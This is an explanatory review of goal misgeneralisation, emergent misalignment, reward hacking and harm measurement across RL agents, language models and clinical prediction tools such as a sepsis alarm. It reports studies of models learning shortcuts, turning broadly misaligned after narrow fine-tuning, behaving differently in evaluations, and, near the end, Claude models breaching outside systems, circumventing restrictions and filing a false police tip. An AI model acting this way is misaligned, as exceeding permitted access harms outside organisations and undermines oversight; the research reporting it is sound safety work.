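The best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, but in the test levels it was at a random accessible spot. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

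An agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident, so a success rate means little without a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, describes an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end. When the coin was placed at random, the agent got it in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving right past it, so it may have scored slightly higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

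The reward was correct in every training level, but "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward there, so training did not favour either goal. The agent could also have learned "go to the wall". Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin from the part that chooses actions.

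In another test, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. A third agent was rewarded only for opening chests, which required keys. It trained where chests were twice as common as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys were twice as common as chests, it still went out of its way to collect them all, although half of them were useless.

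Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as goal-directed behaviour that earns a low reward in the new environment. They give a formal test for goal-directedness but, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, they don't define a low reward. How often agents are judged to misgeneralise therefore depends partly on which rewards the experimenter counts as low.

More varied training greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun, even when the coin was placed at random in only 2% of the training levels. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level could cope with coins anywhere in it. But the designers of these experiments knew to vary the coin's position. A developer who doesn't know which feature will change needs a way to find the cases that would reveal the failure.

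### Training against the worst case

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose using an adversary to find levels where the agent does badly. They first prove that maximising the average reward is not enough. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of a mouse's training mazes, and the mouse scores 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 otherwise. A mouse that always runs to the corner scores 0.99 on average, while a perfect mouse scores 1. Real training never reaches the exact optimum. If it stops within 0.01 of the best average, it can end with the corner-running mouse, which scores 0 once the cheese is never in the corner.

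Their first theorem generalises this example. If the share of revealing levels in training is no larger than the tolerated shortfall, some policy within that tolerance pursues the wrong goal after the shift. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce that policy.

The alternative is to minimise the policy's largest regret in any maze. The corner-running mouse has a regret of 1 in any maze where the cheese is not in the corner, so an adversary who picks the mazes would keep presenting those. A policy that takes an optimal route in every maze has zero regret, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε in each maze, and therefore at most ε on average over any mix of mazes. This is the second theorem, and it rules out goal misgeneralisation however the mix changes.

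The guarantee rests on several assumptions about training:

- The adversary can choose any level that may occur after deployment.
- The agent can train in those levels and gets the correct reward there.
- The agent can see which level it is in. If some features are hidden, no single policy may be optimal in every level that looks the same, and the bound becomes weaker.

Levels can differ in their rules as well as their layout, so the theorem can cover outcome shifts if the designer included them in the set of levels.

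A system with zero regret can still do needless harm, as the two drugs with equal survival rates show. High regret doesn't imply harm either. If the default action is to stay put, a mouse that runs to an empty corner has a regret of 1 but a counterfactual harm of 0, because it would not have reached the cheese by staying put either. Experiments of this kind usually report lost reward and seldom measure counterfactual harm. Researchers could measure it in a simulator by replaying a level with the same random numbers and the default action.

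#### How far practical methods fell short

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the two approaches in three grid worlds. They trained agents with no revealing levels and with shares ranging from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested each agent on 256 revealing levels. The last column shows roughly how large the share had to be before training on average reward led to the intended goal.

| Grid world | Most training levels | Test levels | Share needed |
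|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | cheese in the corner | cheese elsewhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | cheese and dish together | cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

One of the two adversaries tested stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and has the agent train on them again. The other also creates similar levels by randomly editing the stored ones. With either adversary, a share of 1% was enough in the first grid world, and some versions worked with less.

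To estimate regret, an adversary needs the best achievable score in a level. When a graph algorithm computed that score exactly, the editing adversary succeeded in all three worlds, even with 1 revealing level in 100,000. Such an algorithm is rarely available outside simple mazes. The practical substitute is the best score the agent has achieved in the level. With this substitute, the editing adversary achieved a lower average reward than ordinary training in Keys and chests. High scores rarely happen by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimates were misleading and the adversary picked the wrong levels.

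The methods also failed when none of the training levels were revealing, because the adversary had no revealing levels to store and its edits couldn't create any. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese out of the corner, the editing adversary could prevent the failure even without revealing levels to start from.

### Predicting which goal an agent will pursue

If developers can't prevent every wrong goal, they might still be able to predict which one an agent will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one object, and another 96 trained on one object and then on a second. The researchers then put each of the 108 agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, running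 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs of objects. Some objects had a colour or shape that no agent had seen in training.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 90% of held-out pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Features of the first training object kept their influence after training on the second. If the two objects shared a feature, its influence grew, and the agent learned less about the new features.

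Latent policy gradients, a method for predicting this behaviour, simulates training with a few numbers instead of the agent's 4.8 million parameters. Each feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. The odds that an agent goes to one object rather than another are e to the power of the difference in their values. The simulated training raises the goal object's value until it reaches a fixed target. More salient features get a larger share of each increase.

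Suppose, for illustration, that the target is 5, all values start at zero, and each increase adds four times as much to shape as to colour.

| Training | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Red ring | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4 |

In the third row, a red ring is already worth 1 when the second stage starts, because it is red. Training has to add only 4 more, of which 0.8 goes to red and 3.2 to the ring shape. The ring shape therefore ends up worth less than if the agent had trained on it alone. Given a black cross and a black ring, this agent goes to the cross about 2.2 times (e^0.8) as often as to the ring, although its latest training rewarded it for reaching a ring.

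The full model also lets training on one feature change the value of another. It has 57 fitted parameters, which all agents share. Brown and Young fitted it to 298 agents, including 190 that trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. It predicted the observed choices more accurately than every alternative they tried, including one that ignored all but the last stage of training. It also did best when they fitted it to agents with one training stage and tested it on agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order has an effect but explains little of the variation.

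These results come from one type of neural network in one kind of maze, with one training run for each combination of goals. The new objects differed from the old ones only in colour and shape, which the researchers had chosen in advance. The method can't predict the effect of a feature that the model doesn't include.

### Language models that learn a shortcut

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a version of CoinRun for language models. They used reinforcement learning to train models on 1,266 multiple-choice maths problems in which the correct answer was always option A, and trained control models on the same problems with the options shuffled. The table shows the results for one of the smaller models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on new questions with shuffled options.

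| Measure | Control | Answer always A in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in maths | 67% | 26% |
| Chose A in maths | 33% | 99% |
| Reasoned correctly but chose a wrong option | 11% | 43% |
| Chose A in other subjects | 27% | 77% |

The third row shows that the model often worked out the right answer and then answered A anyway, so it had not simply lost its ability to do maths. The effect varied a lot between models, and the larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy after the same training.

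The habit also affected a moral question. Asked to choose between a harmful option and honest work, the model with the biased training chose the harmful option 84% of the time when it was option A and never when it was option B. This was a single question, but swapping the options showed that the model was choosing by position rather than content.

Mishra and colleagues then retrained the biased models on shuffled problems. Only some recovered fully in maths. In two runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the retrained model still chose A on about 84% of questions in other subjects. Retraining in one environment therefore doesn't guarantee that the bias disappears in others.

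Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a model in which training on one set of questions ruins performance on another. They first taught it to imitate two characters. One answers questions labelled "A" and refuses those labelled "B", while the other does the opposite. They then rewarded it for correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on these rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. The training had only selected the first character, so the model hadn't lost any knowledge. The design is artificial, but it shows that a model can improve in training while failing completely elsewhere.

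### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In emergent misalignment, training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated settings. Betley and colleagues discovered this when they trained OpenAI's finished GPT-4o model further on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, and 6% on 48 that the researchers had registered in advance. When the training requests explained that the code was for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

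Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with other training data in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When someone needed money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on correct advice about the same subjects did not become misaligned. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused the effect. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 27% of the time after training on bad medical advice, 35% after bad financial advice and 27% after dangerous advice about sports.

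Reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a scoring system, had mixed effects. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that misalignment rose clearly when models started to reward hack in training, and did not rise in runs where they never learned to. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment from reward hacking on real coding tasks, but did find more deception and sabotage of oversight.

#### Remedies that hide the problem

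Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code with about 200 harmless examples. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that such remedies may work only on the usual test questions. They trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, then tested them once with the plain questions and once with an added instruction to format the answer like code.

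| Insecure code in training | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, code format | GPT-4.1, plain | GPT-4.1, code format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who used only the plain questions would have concluded that the models were almost harmless. The trigger doesn't have to involve code. In another experiment, 20% of the training data were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was on a fishing trip.

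Training on harmless data afterwards worked better than mixing it in. After 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o's misalignment rate with the code format fell to 0.41%, still ten times the rate without that format. Even GPT-4.1 models trained on the security-course data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question resembled the training requests, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero.

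Nadaf prevented the misalignment more directly, by blocking a few directions in the model's internal activity that separate reckless from cautious speakers. Blocking them throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being trained to produce.

#### How much the effect varies

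Emergent misalignment doesn't always appear. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training data were ordinary conversations, and only one of six models showed significant misalignment, at 18%. The standard control, insecure code written for a security course, can also produce misalignment. When Nadaf trained a mid-sized model on the original code datasets, 4.5% to 8.0% of its answers were misaligned after training on the control, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% after training on the ordinary insecure code.

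Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison, in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 test items, leaving out items on the same subject as the training data. They divided the rise in the rate of each behaviour by the largest rise possible, so a rise from 60% to 77% counts as 0.17 / 0.4, or about 0.43.

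| Model | Average over all behaviours | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no change, so the bad answers caused the rise. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, since it also did 6.7 percentage points worse on ordinary tests. Qwen3.8's score may be due to its unusual design, because the fine-tuning method reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers. This result doesn't show that the model would resist other kinds of training.

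In these studies, other language models grade the answers, and nobody acts on the answers. The rates therefore measure unwanted behaviour, not counterfactual harm, which would depend on what users did with an answer and what they would have done without it.

### Why no finite set of tests is enough

A single well-designed experiment can prove that a failure exists, and a comparison can show that one training method beats another on the shifts tested. Neither can establish safety under every shift, because a policy could behave well on a finite set of tests and badly in a case outside it. The models studied by Dubiński and colleagues nearly do this when the tests contain only plain questions.

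More training data of the same kind can't rule out such a policy either. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may lead to goal misgeneralisation whenever two goals call for the same behaviour in the training environment but different behaviour elsewhere. Inspecting the data may not help. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that models became misaligned after training on number sequences from a misaligned model, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

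Larger tests find more failures. On the eight questions that most studies use, the models that Domingues and colleagues trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00, but on the larger test, discrimination rose by 0.18. Anthropic has added new tests to its pre-release checks after the earlier checks failed to warn of serious misalignment in its models.

Testing every case is feasible only in very small worlds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could test a mouse with the cheese in 122 positions in one maze. But a maze with 100 squares that may each contain a wall has 2^100 possible layouts, or about 10^30. Minimising worst-case regret avoids having to try them all, but only if the adversary can find the layouts where the agent fails.

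## Evidence from systems in use

Hospitals and AI companies can't test every case in advance either, but many cases that no tester thought of come up once their systems are in use. Researchers can use these cases to learn whether changed conditions matter in practice. Harm is harder to establish, because in each study researchers have to choose a baseline and estimate what would have happened otherwise.

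### A sepsis alarm in new hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the software company Epic Systems released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

The usual measure of such a model is the AUROC, the probability that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic reported values between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined later studies totalling 922,754 patients and found 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives a range across single studies from 0.47,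 slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

One possible reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, and their habits may differ between hospitals.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had all made this adjustment. The old model, which ran silently for comparison, had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new model did better at every site.

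| Health system | AUROC of new model | Alarm threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan used Emory's alarm threshold of 37, the model would detect fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases. So even after local retraining, a hospital can't safely reuse another hospital's threshold. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, which affected 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

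These differences don't prove an outcome shift, because the mix of patients may explain much of the gap. Michigan and Oregon contributed only large specialist hospitals, where patients were more complex and sepsis tended to develop later.

Harm is naturally judged against the care the same patients would have had without the alarm, and a low AUROC does not measure that difference. If doctors would have missed a case anyway, an alarm that also misses it has not made the patient worse off. But a false alarm can lead to unnecessary antibiotics or take a nurse away from another patient. Staff had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would develop within 12 hours. The study was not designed to measure deaths, and it offers no comparison with having no alarm because all four health systems had used the old alarm before.

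The accuracy figures may be too high. The researchers counted a case as sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alarm that prompts those orders can help make its own prediction count as correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the switch, which suggests that the new model did not change ordering much.

### Accurate predictions that make patients worse off

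A prediction can also come true because doctors acted on it and the patient did worse as a result. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to treat fewer of them, so it builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour. The centre stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours because their prospects are worse, even though theirs are the tumours that respond to radiotherapy.

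The paper gives no survival rates for this example, so the numbers here are invented. Half of 1,000 patients have slow-growing tumours, and radiotherapy makes no difference to them.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors among 500 with slow-growing tumours | 300 | 300 |
| Survivors among 500 with fast-growing tumours | 200 | 100 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

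The new policy causes 100 more deaths, yet the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to about 0.71. With only two possible predictions, the AUROC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of non-survivors who had fast-growing ones. These shares rise from 60% each to 75% and 67%, because the policy harms patients who the model predicted would do badly.

The change in who receives radiotherapy has altered the relation between growth rate and survival that the model had learned. Radiotherapy works exactly as it did before, so this is not an outcome shift. Retraining would make matters worse, because a model trained on the new records would predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours instead of 40%, which would seem to give the centre even more reason to withhold treatment. The error is to treat a forecast of survival under the old policy as an estimate of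 radiotherapy's effect.

A model's accuracy can also fall because doctors use its predictions to help patients. Suppose a model correctly predicts that half of 1,000 people have a 40% risk of a heart attack and the rest have a 20% risk. Doctors give the first group a drug that halves their risk. There are 100 fewer heart attacks, but both groups now have the same risk, so the model's AUROC drops from 0.62 to 0.5. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would withdraw the model.

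Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple setting with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or nobody. In that setting, a hospital can tell harmful models from beneficial ones if it knows the old policy, whether the predicted outcome is good or bad, and whether the AUROC rose or fell. In simulations with moderate treatment effects, the AUROC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1.

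Checking calibration, which means comparing predicted with actual rates, does not solve the problem. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive and only 20% do, which is a warning. But the successful heart model is also miscalibrated once doctors use it, predicting a rate of 40% when the actual rate is 20%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model stays calibrated after deployment, doctors either treat each group as before or have changed treatment only where it has no effect.

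This also complicates the evidence on the sepsis alarm. An earlier validation of Epic's model found a low AUROC, but Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that a low AUROC can partly reflect successful prevention, because doctors who respond to an alert may stop the sepsis that the model predicted.

Their baseline is the treatment policy before the model came into use, and they call a model harmful if a group's average outcome gets worse. This is a form of interventionist harm, so an experiment can measure it. They recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which only randomly chosen caregivers have access to the model. In the radiotherapy example, such a trial would reveal the 100 extra deaths. Like any trial, it would miss harm to some patients that is cancelled out by equal benefits to others.

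### Decision aids that spoil correct judgements

Researchers can detect part of the harm that some decision aids do to individuals. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) examines systems that give an expert a shortlist of answers and require a choice from it. The paper mentions a Google tool that offers such lists for skin conditions. In one study, physicians and nurses who used the tool improved their diagnoses in 1 of every 8 to 10 cases. That figure doesn't show how many diagnoses clinicians would have got right on their own but might get wrong with a shortlist.

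In the systems Straitouri and colleagues describe, a classifier scores every possible label between 0 and 1, and an expert chooses from a list of labels. The list contains the label with the highest score and any other label that scores at least 1 − t, where t is a threshold. At t = 0 the list has one label, so the expert has no choice, and at t = 1 it has every label, so the expert decides unaided. Straitouri and colleagues say the aid does harm when an expert who would have been right alone is wrong with the list.

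If the list omits the right label, an expert who would have chosen it is certain to be wrong. Researchers can count these forced errors before anyone uses the aid. They need only the experts' unaided judgements, the correct answers and the lists the system would have shown. This meets Kallus's condition because the outcome under one of the two options is certain.

A list that includes the right label might still mislead someone, for example by making a wrong answer more prominent. Straitouri and colleagues offer two assumptions about this:

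- Anyone who picks the right label from a longer list would also pick it from a shorter list that contains it. Forced errors are then the only harm. No experiment can verify this, because it compares two choices by the same person in the same situation.
- Experts do at least as well on average with the shorter list. An experiment can check this, but it gives only a range for the harm.

Under the second assumption, when a list contains the right label, experts choosing from it are wrong no more often than they would be alone. The additional harm therefore can't exceed the share of cases in which the list contains the right label and the unaided expert is wrong. If experts alone are right 77% of the time and every list contains the right label, the additional harm could be anything from 0 to 23%. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that the range is often wide.

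To keep harm below a chosen limit α, they collect n cases and count the forced errors k for each value of t. They accept values of t for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 cases and a limit of 1%, the aid may cause up to 9 forced errors, which leaves room for the next case to be a forced error too. If the first assumption holds and new cases come from the same distribution, average harm stays within the limit.

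The researchers tested the method on 32,431 judgements that 145 people had made about distorted photographs, with 16 possible labels. On the most distorted photographs, people without an aid were 77.1% accurate, and the five classifiers were between 69.1% and 84.6% accurate. Every aid that shortened the list of labels did some harm, and the settings with the highest accuracy exceeded a harm limit of 1%. A second data set, with 194,407 choices by 2,751 people who had used such lists, led to the same conclusions. Both analyses relied on the first assumption, so they would miss any harm from lists that contained the right label.

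Straitouri and colleagues leave distribution shifts to future work. Suppose a clinic buys a new camera and the classifier misreads its images. The lists of possible diagnoses shown to doctors will omit the right one more often, and the 1% guarantee on harm will no longer apply. The clinic may not notice, because doctors who always use the aid no longer record what they would have decided alone. To measure harm again, the clinic would have to collect new unaided judgements.

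### When AI assistants refuse

An AI assistant can avoid giving dangerous help by refusing, but a refusal can also lead to injury. *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a safety evaluation as a measure of whether a response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. Anthropic's evaluations include requests with a harmless purpose but a high risk of accidental harm, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. Someone who gets no answer may guess the dose and be injured. If refusal is the default action, that injury does not count as harm.

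A developer can measure how often a model answers harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. The two rates are hard to compare without knowing how common each kind of request is. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a model answers 2% of those and refuses 0.5% of the others. Out of a million requests, it gives 20 dangerous answers and refuses 4,995 harmless requests. A stricter version that halves the first rate and doubles the second gives 10 fewer dangerous answers but refuses 4,995 more harmless requests. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the users would have done otherwise. The stricter version may prevent no harm if all ten users who were refused dangerous answers could have found the same information with a search engine.

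Success rates in tests may also differ from those in use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in long tasks where an agent meets warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six had lower success rates in OpenAI's safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its success rate, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the rate in opposite directions.

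### Tests with real consequences

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic was testing the models on cybersecurity exercises, and their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

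This comes close to a pure change in outcomes. Breaking into a simulated server is the point of the exercise and harms nobody, while the same commands on the internet compromise a real organisation. The models carried over behaviour that suited the situation their instructions described. But we can't tell from the incidents alone whether a model with accurate instructions would have stopped.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, makes it harder to blame every incident on faulty connections. The institute deliberately left internet access on when it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The models in all these exercises ran without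 the cybersecurity safeguards of the released versions, so the rate does not estimate how often this would happen with ordinary users.

Anthropic also searched about 481 million records of model activity for similar cases, using an automatic filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is good evidence that such incidents were rare under the recorded conditions, but it does not guarantee that they would be rare under others. The incidents also do not refute the guarantee for harm-penalised utility, because nobody had built these models to maximise it.

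Less severe cases came to light in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to evade limits in its own tool for fetching web pages.

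Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified the agencies.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of inventing and performing example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out filling in forms. On a page about an unsolved killing, it submitted a police tip form saying it had seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

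The baseline here is Claude leaving the form empty. The people involved were probably little worse off than they would have been in that case, because the police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. If the same tip had reached a detective, it could have wasted investigators' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

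Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This protects outsiders but makes the evaluations less like the conditions in which people use the models.
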